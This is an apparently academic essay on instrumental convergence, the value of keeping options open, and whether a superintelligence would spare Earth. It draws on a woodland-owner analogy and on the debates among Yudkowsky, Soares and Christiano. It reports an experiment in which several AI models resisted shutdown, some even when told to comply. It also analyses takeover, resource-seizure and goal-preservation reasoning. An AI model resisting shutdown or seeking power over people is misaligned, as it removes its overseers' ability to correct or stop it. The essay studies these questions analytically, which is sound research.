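Having many ends makes it more likely that one of them will be important enough to justify the loss. If each possible use has an independent 5 per cent chance of being worth more than the oaks' value of 10, an agent with ten possible uses has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that is worth more. With 100 uses, the chance is above 99 per cent. This is the best argument that an agent with many terminal values would often have an end that outweighs any particular thing it values.

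But the agent would still need to have no better way of achieving that end, and the more general the use, the easier it usually is to find a substitute. If the agent wants old oaks only as a source of energy or carbon, it can usually get the same thing from something it doesn't care about, though perhaps with more effort. Whether a superintelligence would spare the Earth likewise depends on how the value it places on the Earth compares with the extra effort of getting its materials elsewhere.

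Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some reply that acquiring things would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. An agent that values the oaks might, with more intelligence, learn to fell them in an afternoon, but that intelligence would not by itself make their loss matter less to the agent.

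Gallow then asks what one could predict about a rational agent whose desires were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a single decision, the agent would be equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three acts to choose from, each would have at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. But he finds that the agent would be somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance and, over a series of decisions, towards acts that lead to more choices later. These biases can conflict, since plans for seeking power tend to offer more choices but also to be less predictable, and Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger.

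One might object that drawing desires at random makes it too easy to find no pattern, since real agents may share features that random ones lack. But the same point applies to an agent known to value woodland. Its desires are not random, and anyone predicting what it will do to a wood should take that into account.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He also gives agents randomly generated utility functions, and concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it without knowing something about its goals. For example, an owner who exchanged an old oak wood for a coal seam could heat more furnaces but could no longer have an old wood. Whether that owner has more power than one who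 kept the wood depends on what each wants to do.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. But even complete power over a hill doesn't require felling its trees. Since an owner can burn standing oaks later but can't recover burned ones, a general wish for power is a poor reason to burn them before the agent has a definite use for the heat.

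In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that something would serve an agent's goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks arguments for catastrophic risk need a still stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

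He describes two ways an agent with several goals might go that far. It might give much too little weight to what it would destroy, or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. The woodland's owner could go wrong in the same ways, since an owner who values the oaks at 0.1 will burn them for a trivial end, and one who values each new telescope as much as the last will eventually want all the land. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that artificial agents are likely to be like this, though his argument leaves open that some could be.

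Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggest that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to drive people extinct. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about people in other countries. Modest concern protects those people only while the gain from destroying them is also modest, or while a less destructive policy would work as well. The condition that there be no less destructive means can therefore protect something even when the agent gives it little weight.

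In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown might help an agent achieve one of its goals while setting back others, so survival may serve one goal without serving the agent's goals taken together. He adds that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals. An agent that values human welfare, for example, would lose most of what it cares about if it stayed switched on by causing a catastrophe. An agent with more such goals has more to lose. But an agent that wanted only digits of pi would lose little, and even for an agent with many goals, a big enough gain on one could outweigh a small loss on each of the others.

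Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the figure fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. So in two of the three models, an instruction almost entirely overrode the tendency to keep working on an unfinished task. Staying on would have harmed nobody, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm any of the models would accept in order to finish.

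### Destroying something as a threat

Sometimes an agent can benefit from being ready to destroy something, even though destroying it would achieve nothing. Suppose a neighbouring baron wants the wood as a hunting ground and may attack the agent's village to get it. The agent would lose 30 in an attack, but the trees would be left standing. Because the agent values the trees for their own sake, it would be glad they survived even if the baron owned them. The chance of an attack is 0.5, but it falls to 0.1 if the agent threatens to burn the wood, which is worth 10 to the agent.

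| Policy | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Threat that the agent will carry out | 0.1 | 30 + 10 | 4 |
| Bluff that the baron believes | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

The threat cuts the expected loss from 15 to 4. But if the baron attacks anyway, burning the wood would serve no purpose and would raise the agent's loss from 30 to 40.

The condition about less destructive means favours bluffing, because a bluff that works equally well never results in the loss of the agent's wood. A less convincing bluff is still better than a sincere threat if it keeps the chance of an attack below about 13 per cent. But bluffing is no use if the baron can tell what the agent will really do.

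The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the moral version of this problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), with nuclear retaliation in mind. He argued that it can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong to do. An intention to retaliate may have good effects, such as preventing an attack, whether or not anyone carries it out. On this view, the reasons for making the threat justify intending to burn the wood but not burning it.

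But then an agent that is both rational and good may be unable to sincerely threaten to burn the wood, because it knows that after an attack it would have no good reason to do so. Kavka later illustrated this with a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know this at midnight, you may be unable to form the intention.

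David Gauthier, by contrast, argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it is also rational to follow it when deterrence fails, because only an agent that would carry out the policy can have its benefits. This is close to what Gallow calls resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it even when it would do better by deviating. The more orthodox "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage. It would foresee that it would spare the wood, and a baron who understood this would not fear the threat.

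On the resolute view, whatever justifies the policy also justifies the fire. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasons pass from ends to means, since the fire has no end left to serve by the time it is lit. A resolute agent could reply that burning the wood was part of a plan that served an end. But after the attack, the agent can still save something worth 10 by not burning the wood.

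Gallow also mentions agents that can bind their future selves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The agent could rig the wood with a device that automatically sets it on fire if the baron attacks. The agent would then decide only once, when installing the device, and could justify that decision by the fall in expected loss from 15 to 4. A later fire would be a foreseeable risk of installing the device, like the risk of a campfire spreading in dry weather, and would need no justification of its own because nobody would decide to light it.

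Sometimes the fire serves a further end. Suppose the agent has a second wood worth 10, and another baron is watching. If burning the first wood makes the threat to burn the second credible, and sparing it would leave the agent unable to deter anyone, burning it loses 10 and saves 11 in the next attack. The net gain of 1 would justify the fire in the ordinary way if the agent could not gain a reputation with a smaller loss.

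Bostrom describes another way an agent could make its commitments credible, which is to adopt keeping its word as a new final goal and let others verify the change. If that goal were worth 12 to the agent, it would gain 12 and lose 10 by burning the wood after an attack. Judged by its original values, the agent should make this change, because it would reduce the expected loss from 15 to 4. Kavka drew a similar but less comfortable conclusion, that it could be right for a good agent to corrupt itself to make a threat sincerely.

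### Ceasing to value the wood

If an agent can add a terminal value because it is useful, it might also drop one that interferes with its other goals. If it could take a pill that made it stop caring about the oaks, it would no longer count burning them as a loss. It could then cast the mirror for a net gain of 15, compared with 12 if it bought coal.

Taking the pill would be a mistake by the agent's current values, because the agent would then burn the oaks, a plan it now values at 5, instead of buying coal, which it values at 12. If burning the oaks were already the best plan, the agent would burn them without the pill. So the pill can change what the agent does to the oaks only by leading it to choose a plan that is worse by its current values. The pill might still spare the agent some grief, which the agent could count as a benefit.

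This is an instance of what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it keeps them, so it has an instrumental reason to do so. But Bostrom allows that an agent might change its goals to make a promise credible, because others care what its goals are, or because it values having different goals as an end in itself, as when someone wants to become more compassionate. It might also discard a value if storing it takes more resources than the value is ever likely to be worth.

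Gallow's analysis gives this view some support. If an agent will later choose between two outcomes, changing its desires can lead it to choose the one it now likes less, but in simple cases would not lead it to a better choice than it would have made anyway. He therefore finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, though with exceptions. In one, an agent wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one changes its desire back. The best way to achieve its present goal is to press the left-hand button and let its goal change.

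Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal, they say, does not thereby fail at any point to take the means to the goals it has at that time. While the agent still values the oaks, it can take every means that its goals require. Once it has stopped valuing them, protecting them is no longer one of its goals, so it does nothing irrational by burning them.

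Work on rationality over time leaves some room for this argument. In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Ferrero (2012) notes that the standard requirements, such as intending the means you believe necessary to your ends, apply to attitudes a person holds at the same time. It is less clear whether any requirement links a person's attitudes at different times. In *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, Ferrero (2014) argues that there are rational pressures on attitudes across time, but that their scope is limited.

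The timing argument is most convincing when a value fades on its own. An owner who slowly loses interest in woodland has not chosen a bad means to anything. Taking a pill is different, because the agent must decide to take it while it still values the oaks. It can compare the consequences then, and a maximiser that does so will be comparing 5 with 12.

That comparison assumes that the agent judges the future by its present values. If it judged each outcome by the values it would hold in that outcome, it would score taking the pill at 15 and refusing at 12, so it would take the pill. But such an agent would have the same reason to replace every value that ever required a sacrifice with one that is easy to satisfy, such as wanting the sky to be above the ground. We could hardly say that it had cared about the oaks for their own sake.

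Whether dropping the value removes the burden also depends on where the burden came from. If the agent only had to act consistently with its own values, it no longer has to justify burning the oaks after taking the pill, though taking the pill may have been irrational. If the burden came from the value of the oaks themselves, as Raz and Nebel think, the agent must still justify burning them. The Bootstrapping Problem suggests that people cannot create reasons simply by adopting an intention, and on this view they cannot remove reasons by changing how they feel either.

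On Scheffler's account, the pill may remove the agent's own special reason to protect the oaks, along with its attachment to them. But the neighbours still love the wood, and the agent would still have to justify the fire to them.

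## When destruction cannot be undone

Before burning its oaks, an agent should compare that plan with every other available one, including waiting. If it keeps the oaks now, it can still burn them in twenty years, but once it burns them it cannot change its mind. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and, separately, *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that this difference can give even a pure maximiser a reason to hold back, without any attachment to the trees or bias in favour of what exists.

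### Krutilla's case for wild places

Some American conservationists followed the forester Gifford Pinchot, who wanted to manage nature for human use, and others followed the naturalist John Muir, who wanted to leave wild places alone. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how resource economists sided with Pinchot until John Krutilla, of the research institute Resources for the Future, gave them a way to accept Muir's view as well. Krutilla argued that preferring an untouched valley is just as "economic" as preferring a dam, since either choice has an opportunity cost.

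On this view, people who loved wild things no longer had to invent uses for them. Banzhaf (2017) quotes the conservationist Aldo Leopold's story about ornithologists who tried to save songbirds by citing shaky evidence that insects would eat us up without the birds.

In his 1967 paper "Conservation Reconsidered", Krutilla suggested that advances in technology might have made the traditional worry about saving natural resources for later generations outdated. He was more concerned about natural environments that technology could not reproduce. In his institute's magazine, Krutilla (1967) wrote about large and often irreversible changes to the American landscape and its plants and animals. According to Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), economists remember him mainly for listing different reasons to value the environment: people use it, they may be glad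 that a unique landscape exists, and they may want to keep the chance to enjoy it later. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed how keeping a choice open can be valuable to someone who will know more later.

### Two chances to decide

Suppose the agent can clear its wood for observatories now, or keep it and decide again in twenty years. Cleared land yields 6 units of value in each period. The wood yields 5 in the first period. If a fungus in its soil is harmless, the wood will mature and yield 12 in the second period; otherwise the oaks will die and it will yield 0. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the agent will know which one will happen before it decides again. Later units count as much as earlier ones, and cleared land stays cleared.

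| Plan | First period | Second period if the fungus is harmless | Second period if it is deadly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Keep for good | 5 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Keep now, choose later | 5 | 12 | 6 | 14 |

Clearing the wood now yields 6 in each period, for a total of 12. Keeping it for good yields 5 in the first period and an average of 6 in the second, for a total of 11. An agent that compared only these two plans would clear the wood.

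An agent that waits will keep the wood if the fungus is harmless and clear it if the fungus is deadly. The second period then yields 12 or 6, an average of 9, so waiting is worth 5 + 9 = 14. The agent should wait, even though clearing now is better than keeping the wood permanently.

The option value is the amount that learning something later adds to the value of keeping the choice open. Without the news about the fungus, an agent that kept the wood would expect 6 in the second period whatever it then did, so keeping the wood now would be worth 11. With the news, keeping it is worth 14, so the option value is 3. Environmental economists often call this "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea that depended on people's dislike of risk.

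The example also shows how much better clearing has to be. Let y be its yield in each period. Clearing now is worth 2y, and keeping the wood for good is worth 11, so clearing passes the ordinary test if

2y > 11, or y > 5.5

If the agent waits, there is an even chance that it will keep a wood worth 12 and an even chance that it will clear the land for y. As long as y is less than 12, waiting is worth 5 + 6 + y/2. Clearing now is therefore better than waiting only if

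2y > 11 + y/2, or y > 7.33

A yield of 6 or 7 passes the ordinary test but fails the stricter one.

The calculation uses only averages, and the result does not depend on risk aversion, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The mistake is to replace an uncertain future benefit with its average before asking what one will do once the uncertainty is gone. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake.

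Another way to check the answer is to compare what the agent loses by waiting with what it gains. It loses 1 unit in the first period, since the wood yields 5 and cleared land yields 6. In return, it has an even chance of discovering that the wood is worth 6 more than the observatories, and that chance is worth 3 on average. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a similar rule for businesses, which is to make an irreversible investment only when the cost of putting it off exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

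One can still misuse an option value after calculating it correctly. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that a decision-maker should also count the value of being able to act later without learning anything new. Suppose clearing yields 7 per period. Clearing now is then worth 14, which is 3 more than keeping the wood for good. The option value of 2.5 is too small on its own to justify waiting. But the agent could also keep the wood now and clear it later without learning anything, for a total of 12, which is 1 more than keeping it for good. Adding this 1 to the option value gives 3.5, which is more than 3, so the agent should wait.

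Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility reduces the net benefit of development, which one then weighs in the usual way. Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible acts are always wrong. In the example, an observatory that yielded 8 per period would justify clearing the wood at once.

The effect on real decisions may be small. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a book on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forests in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to people in other countries.

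Option value can also count against helping the environment now, when paying for the help is the irreversible commitment. Corrigan and colleagues asked people at Clear Lake in Iowa how much they would pay to clean up the water immediately, when they could instead wait a year and learn more about what cleaner water was worth to them. The estimated value of that chance to learn was more than 75 per cent of what people would otherwise pay on average, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

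### What the result depends on

The agent must be able to learn something that could change its decision. If it will never find out whether the fungus is deadly, or will find out only after the second decision, keeping the wood now is worth only 11, and the agent should clear the land. Learning also wouldn't help if the wood were certain to yield more than 6 in the second period, because the agent would keep it whatever it learned.

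Clearing must also be harder to reverse than keeping. If the agent could restore the wood in the second period without giving up any value, it could take 6 units from the observatories now and still choose the better of the two uses later, which is worth 9 on average. Clearing now would then be worth 15, compared with 14 for waiting.

Most cases lie between fully reversible and irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The OECD chapter gives the example of a secondary forest that looks much like the lost original but is ecologically different. In the woodland example, suppose restoring the trees would reduce the agent's payoff by R. If R is less than 6, the agent would restore them after learning that the fungus was harmless, so clearing now is worth 15 − R/2. That is more than 14 only if R is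 less than 2. The agent should therefore wait if R is more than 2, even though the wood can be restored.

Sometimes the agent can learn only by destroying part of what it values. Suppose it can find out whether the fungus is deadly only by felling a tenth of the wood and examining the roots. Each part of the wood yields its share of the values in the table. If the agent fells that tenth now, the felled part contributes 1.2 and the rest 12.6, for a total of 13.8. Clearing everything is worth 12, and clearing nothing is worth only 11, since without the trial the agent learns nothing. In this case, the need to learn is a reason to fell some of the wood.

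Fisher and Hanemann compare this with drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But they think people can usually study the benefits of preserving a place without developing it, for example by testing native plants for medicinal uses. If the agent could learn just as much from a soil sample, it would have a weak justification for the trial felling.

The result is also less general when the agent can choose how much to clear. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about all-or-nothing choices need changing when many levels of development are possible. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to move benefits between periods. An agent that badly needs its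 benefits spread evenly over time may therefore be an exception.

### When waiting is the irreversible loss

Suppose a comet will pass this year and not return for thousands of years. Observing it would be most of the observatories' useful work, so if the agent waits, they will yield only L in the second period, where L is less than 6. Waiting is then worth 11 + L/2, while clearing now is still worth 12, so the agent should wait only if L is more than 2. If L is 0, waiting is worth 11, the same as keeping the wood for good, because the option to clear later has no value.

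Waiting may also destroy the thing the agent hopes to protect. If a fire is moving towards the wood, felling a strip now may save the rest. If the owner waits to see whether the wind changes, the whole wood may burn. Felling the strip is irreversible, but it may leave the owner with more choices tomorrow than doing nothing.

In climate policy, both acting and waiting can cause losses that cannot be undone. Some people argue for delaying emissions cuts because the science is improving and money spent on cuts cannot be recovered. But the OECD chapter points out that warming and its damage may increase during the delay, and that these may also be irreversible. Doing nothing therefore does not necessarily keep the most options open. One has to compare what each course of action would close off, how likely one is to want it later, and what it would then be worth.

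### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which appears in treaties and some countries' laws, also concerns decisions that people must make before the evidence is complete. Gollier and Treich write in *Precautionary principle* that it suggests the prospect of scientific progress should not justify delaying preventive measures. Keeping the wood is a preventive measure, so under both this principle and the advice to wait, the agent should not commit itself to the damage merely because nobody has yet proved how bad it would be.

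Economists have studied when this advice is sound. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study how much people should use a good that may cause damage later, given that science will reveal more about the damage. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, ask more generally when precaution is efficient. On this approach, precaution follows from weighing costs and benefits over time, so an agent needs no separate principle of precaution.

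Critics of the precautionary principle tend to object that it rules out too little or too much. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports the complaint that weak versions are trivial, since nobody thinks people need certainty before they take precautions. In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein argues against more demanding versions. Because there are risks on all sides, he says, taking precautions against all of them would rule out every step, including doing nothing. In the woodland case, felling the trees might wipe out an unknown beetle, but without the observatories people might fail to notice an asteroid in time. If the agent had to avoid every possible disaster, it could neither fell the wood nor keep it.

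Option value avoids the objections of triviality and paralysis, at least in the two-period example. It raises the yield needed to justify clearing from 5.5 to 7.33, but a yield of 8 is still enough. The agent also doesn't need an exact probability. If p is the chance that the fungus is harmless, waiting is worth 11 + 6p, which is more than 12 whenever p is above one in six. An agent that knew only that p was between 0.3 and 0.8 should therefore still wait. If the range included one in six, the expected totals would no longer be enough to decide, and the agent would need another rule, such as Bewley's rule of keeping to the default.

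In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends a limited form of precaution: when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In the example, the agent gives up 1 unit for its option by accepting 5 in the first period instead of 6. Sunstein warns that every choice may risk irreversible harm, so buying one option may mean giving up another.

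### An agent unsure of its own values

An agent might know exactly what will happen to its oaks but not how much they matter. Suppose it expects to spend the next twenty years considering whether woodland is valuable for its own sake. If it decides that woodland matters a great deal, the wood will count for 12 in the second period, and if it decides that woodland doesn't matter, 0. If the two conclusions are equally likely, the calculation is the same as before, and the agent should keep the wood until it knows.

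Earlier, an agent unsure how much weight astronomy deserved could use the average weight. That works if the agent has to choose only once. If it can choose again after learning the right weight, using the average leaves out the value of being able to respond to what it learns.

Doubts about the value of astronomy can also give the agent a reason to keep the wood. Suppose the wood will certainly yield 6 in the second period, while the observatories will yield 12 or 0, depending on how much the agent decides knowledge is worth. Clearing now is still worth 6 + 6 = 12 on average, and waiting is still worth 5 + 9 = 14. Whichever of the two values is in doubt, the wood has the advantage that the agent can later exchange it for observatories but cannot reverse the exchange.

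Chakrabarti (2025) makes this kind of argument in an open letter to future AI systems, based on an earlier letter by James Miller and others. Chakrabarti asks such a system to spare humanity partly because it should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and might discover, for example, a universal morality that values biological life. Chakrabarti adds that destroying the biosphere and recreating it later might take more resources than preserving it. Even a system that placed no value on human life could accept this reasoning if it thought it might be wrong about what to value and could find out.

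But an agent can also change its values without learning anything. Suppose this time it is sure that the wood will be worth 0 in the second period, but thinks there is an even chance that a drug in the water will make it love oaks and refuse to fell them. By its present values, waiting is worth 5 plus half of 6, or 8, because it gets the 6 only if the drug has no effect. Without the drug, waiting would be worth 11. Clearing now is worth 12 either way, so the prospect of coming to love the oaks gives the agent a stronger reason to fell them now.

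Uncertainty about future values therefore favours waiting only if the agent trusts the process that will change those values. It might trust careful argument, or years of walking in the wood, but not drugs or flattery. The boundary is not always clear, because someone who grows fond of oaks after moving next to them may have discovered their value or simply grown used to them.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can compare 12 units under one view of what matters with 6 under another. If it cannot, it faces incomparable values as well as ignorance about which view is right. The agent may also never settle the question, and the less it expects to learn, the less it has to gain by waiting. For example, a philosopher who has been undecided for thirty years about whether forests have value for their own sake has only modest grounds for expecting to settle it in another twenty.

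### A burden that learning removes

The option value grows with the agent's uncertainty. It is 3 when p, the chance that the fungus is harmless, is one half. It falls to 0.6 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and to zero when the agent is certain either way. When p is 0.1, the agent should clear the wood now, because clearing is worth 12 and waiting is worth 11.6. When p is 0.9, it should keep the wood, mainly because the wood will probably be worth 12.

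News can temporarily increase the burden of justification. If a soil test raised p from 0.1 to 0.5, the option value would rise from 0.6 to 3, and the agent should then wait when it would otherwise have cut down the trees. But on average, news lowers the option value, which falls to zero once the agent has learned everything it is going to learn.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein distinguishes two reasons people call a loss irreversible. It may remove flexibility they may need later, or it may take away something distinctive in kind. A well-informed owner who has no further use for flexibility could still cause the second kind of loss by destroying the last woodland of its type.

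Cohen's conservatism is closer to the concern about distinctive things, though he would apply it to any existing valuable thing, even an ordinary one. Suppose the agent learns for certain that its wood will yield 5 in each period and observatories would yield 6. Felling the trees gains 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. A maximiser with nothing left to learn should fell them. A conservative who requires a net gain of at least 3 should keep them, because the reason for requiring that margin does not depend on the agent's uncertainty.

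Option value is also a reason to preserve things that Cohen did not want to defend. An owner who is unsure whether coal will be worth more next year has the same kind of reason not to burn it now, even if they value the coal only for its heat.

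## Would a superintelligence with many goals spare the Earth?

A superintelligence deciding what to do with the Earth is in much the same position as the woodland's owner. It could use the planet's matter and sunlight for almost any end, and it may or may not value what is already there. People who argue about this case mostly want to predict what the AI would do, whereas the earlier sections were about what would justify its choice. But the predictions depend on familiar questions about how much the agent values a thing and whether something else could take its place.

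### An AI that does not care

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people and other sentient life would kill them by using up what they live on. Plants and animals contain energy, and burning them would let the AI carry out its other plans a little sooner. Even if it left them alone, they would freeze once it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's energy.

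Soares argues that the AI would have reason to burn the biosphere for energy even though the Sun holds far more, because it can harvest both. Unlike the woodland's owner, this AI counts no loss when it burns living things, so any net gain in energy is enough. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival to it, and that the AI would probably find killing them easier than watching them all.

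In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) writes that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with a shell of solar collectors would give up that share of its energy if it left a gap for the Earth. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which Arnault will not send you merely because he can afford to.

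The comparison shows that a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want. It doesn't show that an AI would not want to spare the Earth, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. If Arnault spent $77 on a cookie, his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than the size of his fortune. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs roughly 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

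People could keep their sunlight by trading with the AI only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Soares mentions horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car because cars were more useful. The horses that remain are there because some people like them.

### An AI that cares a little

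The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that indifference is not the most likely reason for an AI to kill people. He guesses that killing everyone would give the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main drawback of sparing them, for the AI, is delay. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth liveable might slow it down by closer to a month than a year. If the resources within the AI's reach dwindled steadily to nothing over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion of them.

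When the cost is this low, a very small terminal value can decide the matter. Let everything the AI could achieve by using all its resources be worth 1 to it. Let c be the share of resources it gives up by sparing the Earth, and v the value it places on the Earth's survival. If each extra unit of resources is worth the same to it, the AI should spare the Earth when

v > c

If c is a billionth and the AI values the Earth at a v of a millionth, it gains a thousand times what it loses by sparing the Earth. If extra resources have diminishing returns, the last billionth is worth less than a billionth of the total, so sparing the Earth can be worthwhile at an even smaller v. If v is zero, the AI should destroy the Earth however small c is.

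Christiano argues that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that to preserve the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's example of Arnault, who wouldn't pay $77 for something he doesn't want, because Christiano's examples are things people want a little.

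Their estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing the Earth are also compatible, because Yudkowsky's is a share of one star's output and Christiano's is a share of everything the AI could ever use. An AI that controlled a thousand stars like the Sun would give up less than a trillionth of their output by leaving the Earth its sunlight. They disagree about v. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* humans. But he thinks that making it care even slightly about humans themselves is almost as hard as solving the whole of alignment, which means getting an AI to want what its makers intend.

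An AI's weak preferences could also count against people. Christiano notes that an AI might want the Earth in particular as a site for a giant data centre, or might not like humans very much. Because it would gain so little from the Earth's resources in general, even a weak preference like these would matter more to it than the resources.

### Ten million strange goals

In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having many goals would not make an AI more likely to have one that favours the Earth. They imagine an AI that cares about as many as ten million strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping today's humans happy, alive and free. Each of these goals gives the AI a reason to want the Earth's resources, and it has no terminal reason to leave them where they are.

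However, whether the AI spares the Earth depends on whether any of its ten million goals favors doing so, not on how many goals it has. Suppose all the goals matter equally, so that fully achieving any one of them is worth a ten-millionth of the total. If one goal is for life on Earth to continue undisturbed, sparing the Earth gains a ten-millionth and loses at most about a billionth, so the AI should spare it. If the AI has another strange goal in place of that one, sparing the Earth gains nothing.

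Having more goals helps only by raising the chance that one of them protects people. Christiano thinks this is a real advantage, because an AI with many messy and partly independent preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. If each of ten million goals had an independent one-in-a-million chance of protecting people, the AI would almost certainly have at least one that did. If the chance were one in a trillion, the odds against having even one would be about 100,000 to 1. Nobody knows the right figure. Extra goals could also be cruel. Another participant in the debate asked why an AI that was slightly kind wouldn't also slightly enjoy its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in harmful ways, and said he was only disputing the claim that it wouldn't care at all.

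Even a goal that concerns humans may not protect the ones who exist. Soares says that an AI would spare people only if it enjoyed having them around more than it would enjoy whatever it could build by taking them apart. So it matters whether the AI values existing people or only humans as a kind, and whether it cares about what they want or has its own ideas about how they should be.

The table illustrates this with invented figures for three AIs. Each slightly dislikes quarrelling and gains 4 from any plan that ends it. People don't want the AI to edit or replace them.

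| What else the AI values | Leave people alone | Edit people so that they stop quarrelling | Build better creatures from the same matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having creatures of a human kind | 10 | 14 | 40 |
| The survival of the people who exist | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Those people getting what they want | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The AI that values humanlike creatures replaces everyone, because its goal, like the term √w for woodland, does not depend on which individuals exist. The AI that values the survival of existing people keeps them but changes them against their will. Only the AI that values existing people getting what they want leaves them alone, and even it would change them if it valued ending quarrels at more than 10.

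Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement. Suppose an AI has millions or billions of preferences, and one of them leads it to spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They think its other preferences would distort this one. Conservationists love nature, but if they could, they might well remove parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too.

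Yudkowsky and Soares add that the preference itself has many possible readings. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples show that people could receive a small share of the universe without benefiting much, but not how likely an AI is to settle on a reading that people could live with.

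### Kindness and "pseudokindness"

Christiano and Soares argued about the same point in a separate exchange. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring, at least a little, about whether weak creatures that happen to exist get what they want. He thinks people are kind to cows in this sense because they care slightly about what the actual cows want. If people only enjoyed how cows look, improved cow-shaped objects could satisfy them better. He estimated that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures.

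Humans are the only example we have of a species that could build such an AI, and Christiano thinks they are at least a million times kinder than the one part in a trillion that would be enough to spare the Earth. One example is weak evidence, but he thinks the arguments for expecting no kindness in AI are even weaker, partly because evolution and training would hardly select against such a small amount.

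Soares renamed the attitude "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" carried too many associations. He doubted that people have this attitude. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could do so in a way that also led them to develop and learn the meaning of friendship. A trillionth of the universe is a small share, but an agent still won't use it for one thing if it could use it for something similar that it likes better.

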